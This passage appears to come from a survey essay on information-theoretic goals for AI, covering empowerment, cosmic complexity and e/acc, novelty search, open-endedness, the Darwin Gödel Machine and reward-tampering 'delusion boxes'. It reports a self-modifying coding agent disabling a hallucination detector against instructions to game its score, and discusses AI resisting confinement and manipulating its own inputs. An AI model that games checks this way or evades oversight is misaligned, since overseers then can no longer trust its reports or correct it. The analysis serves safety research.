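A deadline doesn't fully solve the problem. If all the doors are about to lock for good and the rooms have doors of their own, an agent that plans ahead will leave the hall in time. But it will pick the room with the most doors, whatever else is inside, and the same problem will recur there. Similarly, the balanced pole in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation stays upright because it could swing anywhere from that position, but it doesn't swing.

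Klyubin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by recommending empowerment only when everything else is equal. A person with a destination would choose the road that leads there, and would prefer the one with more exits only if two roads were otherwise equally good. This is sensible advice, but it makes empowerment a tie-breaker between plans that serve some other goal. It would not apply to a powerful optimizer that adopted empowerment as its only final goal, because that optimizer would have no other goal by which to judge plans.

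### Whose options?

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment has no reason to care about anybody else's. When io9 asked whether a superintelligence that maximized causal entropy would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said "we don't yet have a universal answer to that". He pointed to automated trading systems, which compete with each other and seem to have come to operate without regard to the human economy. He also pointed to his simulated disks, which cooperated because both gained from it. He expected such an AI to resist confinement.

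Cooperation that lasts only while it adds to the agent's options is a fragile basis for friendliness. People's choices are also a source of noise for the agent. If a person may or may not lock a door, the agent has less control over where it will be in an hour, and it can regain that control by making the person predictable or keeping them away from the door.

Some researchers therefore propose that an AI should maximize the empowerment of the people it serves, because it wouldn't have to know what they want. *AvE* (2020) adds a measure of human empowerment to an agent's reward, so that the agent "clears a path" for the person instead of taking them to a goal. The paper reports that its agents learn to assist people without information about their goals. They can't outperform an ideal assistant that knows the goal, which is to be expected, because some of their effort goes to options the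 person will never use.

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues for the idea on a much larger scale. He suggests that nearly everyone, whatever they value today, would like more health, wealth, power and future options, so an AI that increased these would serve people's values without having to learn them. This is instrumental convergence applied to human beings, and it has the same limit, since people want options largely in order to use some of them.

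Using an option often means giving up others. People have children, take religious vows, sell their businesses and spend their savings on a long journey, and each of these lowers their empowerment over the following years. An assistant that maximized empowerment would advise against all of them and, if it were powerful enough, might prevent them. Sometimes people want help limiting their options. Someone trying to stop drinking may ask a friend to lock up the whisky, but an assistant that maximized only empowerment would refuse, or hand back the key whenever the person asked. An assistant that made exceptions for such commitments would need to know which ones the person really wanted, and empowerment was used to avoid that question.

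*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that increases the influence of a person's actions on the states the person seems to want to reach, rather than on all states. The assistant learns which future states a person may be heading for, given their current action. This should reduce effort wasted on unwanted options. But the paper objects to inferring people's goals because people act imperfectly, may not know their goals, and change their minds. A method that infers people's destinations from their actions is vulnerable to the same problems.

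Channel capacity can also be a misleading measure of what a person can do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that capacity describes what someone can achieve on average over many uses of a channel. Suppose one pharmacy stocks ten drugs and always hands over the right one, which gives a customer 3.3 bits. Another stocks a thousand but hands over a random wrong one half the time, which gives about 4.0 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would send a patient to the second pharmacy. A customer could convey more information there over thousands of orders, but a patient needs the right drug from a single order.

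Conflicts between people are harder still. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) says that the single-agent definition doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect each other. Suppose Anna and Ben share a thermostat with 16 settings. If only Anna can use it, she has 4 bits of control over the temperature and Ben has none. Now suppose both can use it, each person's choice looks random to the other, and either setting is equally likely to prevail. Each then has about 1.2 bits, for a total of about 2.3. An assistant that maximized the total would lock Ben out rather than let both use it at once. Letting them take turns on alternate days would also average 4 bits in total, so by that measure it would be no better than leaving Anna in charge.

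Designers could count the empowerment of the worse-off person instead, which would favor taking turns. They would also have to decide whether Ben's options should count equally if he wanted to use the thermostat to make Anna leave. Information theory can measure each person's empowerment in bits, but it has no rule for weighing one person's bits against another's.

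## Complexity as the direction of cosmic evolution

Some writers treat complexity as a value of the universe itself, perhaps because complexity, unlike options, doesn't belong to anyone. They argue that matter has become more complex since the Big Bang, that this growth follows a law, that intelligence continues it, and that advanced minds will therefore want more complexity, or ought to. "Complexity" has several meanings in this literature, and the argument can switch between them from one step to the next.

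### Five measures

A salt crystal, a gas in a sealed bottle and a living cell are enough to show how far the measures disagree.

In physics, entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside, so it is high for a gas and low for a crystal. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out that a measure of complexity should be low for both simple and random objects. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both fail this test.

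The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, the length of a concise description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random details. The crystal's regularities are its repeating unit and the gas's are its temperature, pressure and composition, so both descriptions are short. A cell's would be very long. But someone has to decide which details are random. Sophistication, a closely related measure, uses the object's shortest program to separate regularities from random details. Aaronson and colleagues show that almost everything a short random process produces has low sophistication, because "a typical output of this process" is already a good description of it. If cells arose from simple beginnings through simple laws and many random events, they also have low sophistication. The measure can distinguish a cell from a gas only if it also limits computing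 time.

Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program for an object takes to run. The shortest programs for a crystal and a gas both finish quickly, so neither is deep. A cell is probably deep, unless there is a shortcut for simulating the evolution that produced it. Aaronson and colleagues object that intricate patterns can form fast, as when cream swirls into coffee.

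Chaisson's measure of complexity is energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per unit of mass. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a resting person about 1.4, over 7,000 times as much. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) credits Chaisson with showing that physical, biological and technological systems have come to sustain ever higher flows. However, a two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms when full reaches 1,000 watts per kilogram, about 700 times the figure for a resting person.

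Functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003, measures how rare it is for a configuration to do a job well:

$$I(E_x) = -\log_2 F(E_x)$$

*F*(*E*<sub>x</sub>) is the fraction of possible configurations that perform function *x* to at least the degree *E*<sub>x</sub>. About a million different RNA strands are ten units long. If 1,024 of them bind to a target molecule at least as well as a given strand, that strand has 10 bits of functional information. If no other strand binds as well, it has 20 bits, the maximum for its length. The same strand may have almost no functional information for binding to a different molecule.

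| Measure | Salt crystal | Gas in a bottle | Living cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Low | High | In between |
| Effective complexity | Low | Low | High, if computing time is limited |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Probably high |
| Energy rate density | Zero if undisturbed | Zero if undisturbed | High |
| Functional information | High for diffracting X-rays into sharp spots | Near zero for filling the bottle evenly | Very high for copying itself |

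### The cosmic views

The French Jesuit and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave this view a religious form in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955). He held that consciousness deepens as matter becomes more complex, and that both are heading for a final unity, the Omega Point. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), divides history into six epochs. The first four are those of physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the matter of the universe, which "wakes up". Kurzweil says that order grows over these epochs. By order he means information that fits a purpose, and he says that better order is sometimes simpler.

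In his transcension hypothesis (2012), the futurist John Smart expects advanced civilizations to move inward, to ever smaller and denser scales, until they leave the visible universe for something like a black hole, which would explain why nobody has found them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), welcomes the growth of mind through the cosmos but treats joy and choice, along with growth, as basic values, so he doesn't rely on the trend alone to say what is good.

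Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement for faster technological progress, relies on this idea much more heavily. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff Jezos (the pen name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord start from thermodynamics. They claim that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (in the physical sense, not Friston's) and turns it into more entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of doing this. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding this process up, and they profess no particular loyalty to biological life.

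### The rise and fall of complexity

*Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* traces the belief that evolution tends toward greater complexity among evolutionists from Lamarck and Darwin onward. The biologist Daniel McShea looked for evidence of this trend and concluded only that "Something may be increasing", as *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) reports. There is better evidence that the maximum complexity of organisms has risen over geological time. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* supports this view by citing several studies that counted things such as cell types and variations in the vertebral column.

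Complexity need not keep increasing just because it has so far. Aaronson and colleagues simulated a cup of coffee as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped two neighboring cells with different contents. To estimate complexity, they blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and measured the size of the compressed file. They estimated entropy from the compressed size of the unblurred picture.

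Entropy rose and leveled off. Complexity rose while tendrils of cream spread through the coffee, then fell as the mixture became uniform. Doubling the width of the grid roughly doubled the peak in complexity and quadrupled the maximum entropy.

In a second version, the cream particles could pass through each other. Complexity seemed to rise and fall here too, but this came mostly from the sorting into three shades and disappeared when the researchers corrected for that. They also proved that complexity never becomes large in this version. For the first version they have only numerical evidence, since the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity.

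They suggest that the universe follows the same curve, from a smooth hot plasma through stars and planets to a thin scatter of particles in about 10<sup>100</sup> years. The second law of thermodynamics would then drive both the rise and the fall in complexity, and someone who wanted to act in line with thermodynamics would have no reason to prefer the rise.

Defenders of a trend toward complexity can answer that they never claimed it holds for the whole universe. The best-known recent defenders, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong, apply their law only where selection operates, and they accept that evolution nearly stops when a planet freezes. This answer is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the cosmos has a direction.

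### Is the trend a law?

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that maximum complexity would rise even if nothing favored it. Life began about as simple as living things can be, so it could spread only toward greater complexity. Suppose a thousand lineages start at level 0 and each moves up or down one level at random at every step, except that a lineage at 0 stays put when it would have moved down. After 100 steps the average level is 7.5, and the most complex lineage has usually reached 30 or more. After 400 steps the average is about 15.5. Someone who tracked only the most complex lineages would see steady progress, but the most likely level is still 0, much as bacteria still flourish.

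Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, concludes that evolution has an arrow of complexity but that it is best understood as a passive trend. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* argues for a real drive. It measures the information that a genome stores about its environment, and likens natural selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that lets only some particles through a door. Experiments with self-copying computer programs give this some support. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) finds strong selection for such information and concludes that it must increase in a fixed environment. But real environments change, which can make the stored information obsolete, and the same paper adds that past extinctions suggest information may not always have been increasing.

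*Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (2026) combines the two views. On its account, selection should maintain or increase only useful complexity. But when complexity is only a slight disadvantage, body plans can drift among forms that work about equally well, and average complexity rises because most of these forms are complex. Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, offers another explanation, that evolution tends to increase entropy production by creating more ways to use free energy. *Mapping life's disparity* reports no consensus and suggests that different processes may dominate at different scales.

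In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) proposed a law that would apply to both living and nonliving systems. Under this law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for some function, which can be simply to persist. For example, stars turned hydrogen and helium into more than 100 elements, and the number of kinds of mineral grew from roughly 20 in the oldest stardust to more than 5,900 on Earth.

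Part of the law follows from the definitions. If selection removes the configurations that do a job badly, the remaining ones do it better, and fewer of all possible configurations can match them. The law also predicts that new possibilities and selection pressures will keep appearing, which does not follow from the definitions. Without them, functional information would stop rising at its maximum, 20 bits for the short RNA strands. Organisms can also become simpler under the law. Wong and colleagues note that when resources are scarce, selection can shorten a genome and discard some of its functions while functional information rises for the function under selection.

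In *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, Root-Bernstein (2024) argued that evolution has no such drive. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, called the disagreement over the phrase "selection for" a matter of semantics and denied that any agent steers nature toward a goal. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch (2025) was harsher. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, he accused physicists, chemists and geologists who announce new evolutionary laws of ignoring decades of theory, confusing mutation with selection, and assuming without evidence that natural selection relentlessly favors complexity.

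In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), the astrobiologist Sara Walker, who has a rival theory of complexity, said she could see no way to test the law objectively. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate the functional information of even a single cell, but replies that nobody can calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, and spacecraft still fly through it. The comparison understates the law's problem, because astronomers can measure where the asteroids are and check their approximations. The law has better support in small systems. Szostak bred RNA strands that bound a target better and better, and their functional information approached the theoretical maximum.

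Wong and colleagues propose one test of their proposed law. On Saturn's moon Titan, acetylene might form graphene, a sheet of carbon that stores hydrogen. The hydrogen could help remake the methane that the chemistry starts from, so the cycle would sustain itself without life. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for this. Finding it would support the law, but if *Dragonfly* found no graphene, a defender could say that selection on Titan was too weak.

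By 2026, *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* had listed the law among the principles of biology. Hazen and Wong had also presented it to general readers in their book *Time's Second Arrow*, which Publishers Weekly called "appealing but underwhelming". Nobody has yet confirmed a prediction that distinguishes the law from ordinary natural selection and chemistry.

### Does intelligence continue the trend?

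According to Quanta Magazine, Hazen thinks minds speed the process up because they can reason, choose and try out ideas without building them. That seems right for functional information, since engineers pick designs much faster than natural selection does, but minds also choose what to select for.

Wong's favorite illustration, according to Carnegie Science, is a cocktail recipe. Bartenders have tried many mixtures and kept the ones that taste good, so the functional information in drink recipes has grown. The law accounts for the growth, but drinkers' taste determines which cocktails survive. If a paperclip maximizer were selecting recipes for metal alloys instead, functional information would grow just as well.

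The e/acc argument starts from a different quantity. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to the physicist Jeremy England. His work builds on a relation for systems surrounded by a steady temperature *T*. A particular sequence of microscopic events that releases heat *Q* into the surroundings is more likely than the same sequence run backward by a factor of

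$$e^{Q/k_BT}$$

A sequence of changes that releases 10 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo. If an outside source keeps supplying energy, matter may drift into arrangements that absorbed it well along the way. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

The relation compares a path with its own reverse. It doesn't rank two different futures, so it gives no general reason to expect the one that produces more entropy. Which future occurs also depends on the barriers to each. Wood in air would release a great deal of energy by burning, but it can stand for centuries because something has to light it first. Wong and colleagues think complex structures exist because barriers like this one slow the approach to equilibrium. England was also cautious about the idea. A reader's comment under *The predictive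 power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him as writing in 2015 that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

Entropy production is also a poor proxy for complexity or intelligence. A forest fire releases in a few hours the energy that trees took decades to store. A defender could reply that a living forest would dissipate more over centuries by continuing to capture sunlight, but then the comparison depends on the period chosen. Jezos and bayeslord avoid this difficulty by calling for greater and smarter civilizations that turn free energy into "utility", but they don't define utility, and no definition follows from the physics.

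A powerful paperclip maximizer would continue the cosmic trend by three of the measures and end it by another. It would surround stars with factories, which would greatly increase energy flow and entropy production, and its machines would hold a great deal of functional information for making paperclips. But the finished product, a vast quantity of identical clips, would have about as much effective complexity as a salt crystal.

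### From a trend to a value

The last step has a predictive version and a moral one. Jezos and bayeslord predict that higher forms of intelligence will win out because they are better at finding resources. But as with the free-energy principle, the survivors could be good at getting resources without valuing them for their own sake. Jezos and bayeslord credit the philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the orthogonality thesis, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but in their notes they don't argue that a mind with other goals would give those goals up.

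Wong and colleagues come closer to describing how complexity could become a final goal. They propose that selection favors systems that can keep inventing new functions, and suggest that art, games and technology may reflect an inherent human desire to experiment. If so, evolution has produced at least one species that values novelty partly for its own sake. This is much stronger evidence about creatures shaped by a long contest for survival than about a machine built to do something else. Wong and colleagues also mention the argument that human inventiveness may ultimately be harmful, because it has brought people close to destroying themselves.

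According to the moral version, people should promote whatever the universe favors. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, saying the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor's claims about nitrogen are true but don't justify letting her die.

A product needn't share the tendency of the process that produced it. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but people who use contraception aren't making a mistake about biology. So even if human values came from the same cosmic process, as a defender might argue, it doesn't follow that people can't judge that process independently.

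Jezos and bayeslord also make arguments that don't depend on the universe having a goal. They say that central planners work with models too simple for a chaotic society, and that a civilization with more variety adapts better. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Someone who cares only about human welfare could judge these claims on the evidence. But the claims concern means rather than ends, and fitness in Fisher's theorem is only success at reproducing. The position also has some internal tension, since a future that the universe exponentially favored would hardly need activists. Jezos and bayeslord answer that regulation can slow progress for a while, even though adaptive systems outperform static ones in the long run.

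An agent that adopted complexity as its final goal would still have to choose between futures that the measure can't rank. *The Beginning and the End* describes one system that can survive situations A, B and C and another that can survive C, D and E. Neither has more functional complexity than the other, although a system that could survive all five would have more than both.

An agent that wanted functional information could create it by selecting for an arbitrary function. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in about 2<sup>226</sup> different orders. Any deck therefore has about 226 bits of functional information, the most a deck can have, for the function of being in exactly its current order. Wong and colleagues can reply that a function counts only if something selects for it, and that whether something does is an objective fact about the deck's surroundings. But a capable agent can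 change the surroundings. It could pick an order at random and build a machine that shreds every deck in any other order. Each surviving deck would then have about 226 bits.

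## Novelty search and open-ended learning

An agent that wanted functional information would first have to pick a function. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed in *Abandoning Objectives*, seems to need no such choice. It evolves programs by selecting those that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not the difference is useful. Lehman and Stanley expect complexity to increase because once the search has tried the simple behaviors, only more complex ones are new.

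### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. The score usually measures how close a candidate came to an objective, but raising it can lead the search away from a solution. In Lehman and Stanley's example, a Chinese finger trap, the only way out is to push the fingers together first, so an algorithm that rewarded fingers for moving apart would never find it.

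Novelty search replaces the score with sparseness:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the candidate's behavior, *μ*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th most similar behavior on record, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer chooses. The record consists of the current population and an archive. A candidate whose sparseness exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviors it has already found. The program still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

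The candidates in the experiments were neural networks that controlled simulated robots. The algorithm started with very small networks and gradually added parts, so simple behaviors tended to appear first.

### Mazes and walking robots

In the first experiment, a wheeled robot had a fixed time to get through a maze whose dead ends led close to the goal. The objective-driven search scored each robot by how near the goal it finished. Novelty search compared only the robots' final positions. A third version selected robots at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

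| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search evaluated about 18,000 robots on average before finding a solution, compared with about 56,000 for objective-driven search. In the hard maze, objective-driven search did no better than chance.

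The second experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. At first every robot falls over. Objective-driven search selects the ones that fall farthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once the robots have tried most of those, a robot has to stay on its feet to do something new. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 meters, with a best of 13.7, and those from objective-driven search averaged 2.88 meters, with a best of 6.8.

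Novelty search failed in the hard maze without its outer walls because a robot could leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty space around it. Each new stopping place counted as novel but gave no information about the maze. But the number of possible behaviors can't be the whole explanation. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last, the number of possible behaviors grew enormously, yet novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They think this is because erratic paths usually require large networks, which the algorithm reaches late.

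Harder mazes also lower the success rate. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested several values of *k* in each maze, and the best settings succeeded in 39 of 50 runs in a very hard maze and 24 of 50 in an extremely hard one. Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general. They note that it doesn't tend to refine a solution once it finds one, and suggest passing promising results to an ordinary objective-driven search.

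### Where the designers' values enter

Novelty search has no objective, but its designer has to decide what counts as a different behavior. Suppose the archive contains one robot, which stopped in a dead end 5 meters east of the goal. Two new robots finish their runs. Robot A stops 5 meters west of the goal, in a corridor that leads to it. Robot B stops 4 meters east of the goal, slightly deeper in the dead end.

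| Measure of behavior | Novelty of A | Novelty of B | The search breeds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | 10 | 1 | A, and explores the corridor |
| Distance from the goal | 0 | 1 | B, and goes deeper into the dead end |

Novelty search explores different parts of a maze depending on how it measures novelty. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs when it compared robots' final positions, but in only 11 of 40 when it compared their distances from the goal. Comparing distances treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it, so the search can discard the one that was on the right track. A crude measure can work well if it distinguishes distant places. When the researchers divided the maze into four squares and recorded only the square where each robot stopped, novelty search still solved the maze consistently.

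Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a system rewarded for finding rarely seen objects has to group similar ones together if there are more possible objects than it can ever meet. What counts as rare then depends entirely on how it groups them.

The designer also chooses the environment. The outer walls of the maze constrained the search much as an objective would have. Designers can also add a minimal criterion, a test that a candidate must pass before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley suggest that natural evolution resembles a passive search for novelty in which the minimal criterion is reproduction, though they say there is no evidence that evolution explicitly seeks novelty.

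A later variant, novelty search with local competition, reintroduces a measure of quality. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes the method, which rewards a creature for being new and for outperforming others with a similar body. The method produced walking creatures ranging from small hoppers to large quadrupeds. A designer who chose a different measure of quality, such as jumping height, would presumably have got different creatures.

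### Open-endedness and the observer

Novelty alone doesn't rule out the noisy television. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to some observer. The observer studies the products up to time *t* and predicts the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The expected error of that prediction is ℓ(*t*,*T*). The system is novel if, for every *t* and *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

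$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

and learnable if, for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$$

Novelty means that there is always a later product that the observer will find harder to predict, and learnability means that studying more of the past always makes the next product easier to predict. Static stops being novel once the observer knows its statistics. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

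The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien who already knows all about aircraft finds nothing new in them. The programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against themselves, were open-ended for professionals, who kept meeting new strategies they could learn from. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from the games, and an oracle that knew perfect play would never see anything new in them.

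Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. The game-playing agent AdA seemed open-ended for about a month of training, then produced fewer new skills. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed body of data isn't open-ended for anyone who can model that data, although it may seem so to a person who can't remember it all.

The observer's interests enter the definition through the choice of prediction error. A student reading research papers, for example, cares about predicting the methods and not the fonts. The definition therefore depends on the observer's values, and without a suitable observer it counts some very dull systems as open-ended. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin once a day and prints the full record of its tosses. Someone who has seen the record for day 10 faces 5 bits of surprise in the record for day 15 and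 10 bits in the one for day 20, so the machine is always novel. Someone who waits until day 14 faces only 1 bit on day 15, so the machine is also learnable. By the formal definition, it is open-ended for anyone who wants to predict its tosses.

For practical uses, Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the noise from the error, which could exclude this machine. They also say that all reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, if being reasonable means predicting roughly as Solomonoff's universal prior prescribes. But such observers could also agree that the coin machine is open-ended.

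### Borrowing a human sense of interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) points out that selecting for learnability still leaves many dull tasks, because countless learnable tasks are minor variations of ones the agent has already learned. *OMNI* therefore uses a large language model to judge which tasks are worthwhile, on the grounds that such models have absorbed much of what people write about what interests or bores them. It reports that agents trained on tasks that were both learnable and interesting by this standard did better than agents trained on tasks picked at random or by learning progress alone.

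Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. What a person would want to learn next may not help an artificial system with a different architecture and different knowledge. A language model also has no special insight into what it could still learn, and its judgment may not be reliable in fields that people haven't explored.

*OMNI* is evidence against the idea that interesting goals emerge from novelty or learning by themselves. It tried general measures of progress and got better results by using human judgments of what is interesting.

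### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some recent systems apply open-ended search to AI agents that rewrite their own code. Schmidhuber had proposed a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed. At each step, an agent chosen from the archive studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, producing a new agent. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

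Agents with higher scores and fewer descendants are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This let the system continue from agents that scored worse than their parents. The score dropped twice along the lineage that led to the best agent.

Over 80 steps, the share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or without letting improved agents do the modifying, did worse on both. The improvements also carried over to a newer language model, with which the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. These results are fairly good evidence that the archive helps, although the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can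 do. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The agents could not change the rules for maintaining the archive or choosing parents, and those rules favored high coding scores, so the search was less free than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective.

### Gaming the measure

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different problem. The language model inside their agents sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run and its results instead of running the tests. To detect this, they had the agent's program insert a marker in the log whenever it used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding this behavior.

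In a run of 150 steps, one agent scored 1.67 points by making real progress on the problem. Another scored the full 2 points after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This disabled the detector, and the imaginary test runs continued. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

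Lehman and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare evolving programs to a genie who grants the letter of a wish, because evolution often reveals that researchers asked for something other than what they meant. This pattern is old, and it doesn't require an agent that wants a high score. The search tries many changes and keeps those that score well, such as disabling a detector.

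Later systems leave less of the process fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure taken over a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the Hyperagents system can edit its own procedure for making modifications and has improved in several domains. The paper calls such systems fully open-ended, but these gains don't show that a system will keep producing new things indefinitely.

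### Safety of open-ended systems

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every change so that people could trace and undo it. They found no malicious behavior. They warn, however, that if a test doesn't cover everything people care about, repeated self-modification could widen the gap between the two with each generation. They also cite Sheth and colleagues (2025), among others, on the danger that the code becomes too complicated for people to understand. Among other safeguards, they suggest a part of the system that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. The disabled detector shows why this matters, because the agents couldn't see its code but could remove the markers it relied on.

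Hughes and colleagues, citing Ecoffet and colleagues (2020), raise a problem specific to correcting open-ended systems. People usually correct an AI agent by changing its objective, but an open-ended system may not have a well-defined objective to change, and it is unpredictable by design. They argue that safety and usefulness go together here, since a system whose products people no longer understand isn't learnable for them and so no longer meets their definition of open-ended. This gives designers a reason to keep people informed, but it doesn't stop a system that people already can't follow. They acknowledge that a superhuman system might still count as open-ended with itself as the observer, and they conclude that human observers must take priority.

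### Searching for novelty and wanting it

These experiments support the claim that when the route to a goal first leads away from it, a search that keeps a varied archive can succeed where one that always heads for the goal gets stuck. A powerful optimizer could use this search method without coming to value novelty for its own sake.

The preference for novelty was in the selection rule, which the researchers wrote, and not in the robots. A network solved the maze because the search had rewarded its ancestors for ending up in new places, but the network itself just drives to the goal and would do the same on every run.

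Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, but this doesn't imply that it would value novelty. They define open-endedness by what a system produces, as seen by an observer. A paperclip maximizer that kept inventing better factories would be open-ended to human engineers, at least until it ran out of improvements, even though it had no interest in surprising them.

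Selection over many generations could matter more. If a system selects agents for how much their descendants improve, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine is meant to do, it may favor agents that try unusual things, and some of those agents might do so for its own sake. But the same selection would also favor agents that explored only as a means to an end, and none of these experiments tested which kind the search produces.

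## Whether information-theoretic goals keep their meaning when the world model changes

Even without selection for valuing information, an agent might come to value it if its other goals stopped making sense. A new physics may not include paperclips, but every world model has to account for data, so surprise, information gain and compression look like goals an agent could keep through any number of scientific revolutions.

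But an agent can't calculate any of these quantities from data alone. Depending on the quantity, it needs a way of grouping outcomes, a reference computer, a set of hypotheses, or a particular set of sensors and actions, and changing any of these can change the number of bits.

### Goals defined over inputs

The simplest way to protect a goal from changes of theory is to define it over the agent's sensor inputs. A light sensor that reports on or off produces a string of ones and zeros whether the agent's world model uses classical or quantum physics. As de Blanc points out, the set of possible input sequences is a part of the world model that stays fixed, so such a goal never needs translating. AIXI has a goal of this kind. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) split each input into an observation and a reward, and made the sum of future rewards the agent's only goal.

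A goal protected in this way is no longer about the world, but designers care about what an agent does to its surroundings. De Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for this, which the agent may try to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses a version of this problem, devised by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent can place a "delusion box" between the world and its sensors and program it to alter the inputs in any way. Like Aslanides's reward-seeking agent with its tile, an agent that wants reward can set the box to show the maximum forever. An agent that wants to predict its next input correctly can make every input the same. Ring and Orseau argue that both would use the box, though Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. The second agent is close to a surprise minimizer, and the box gives it the predictable inputs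 of a dark room without its having to stay in one.

Hibbard's remedy is to define goals over the world model that the agent learns. For example, he wants his dogs to be happy even when he can't see or hear them, and he judges their happiness by his mental model of what is going on in the kitchen. Designers can't know in advance what an agent's model will contain, so they would have to supply descriptions, such as images or measurements, for the agent to match against it. Hibbard concedes that a description may match nothing in the model, so a goal defined this way could still lose its meaning when the model changes.

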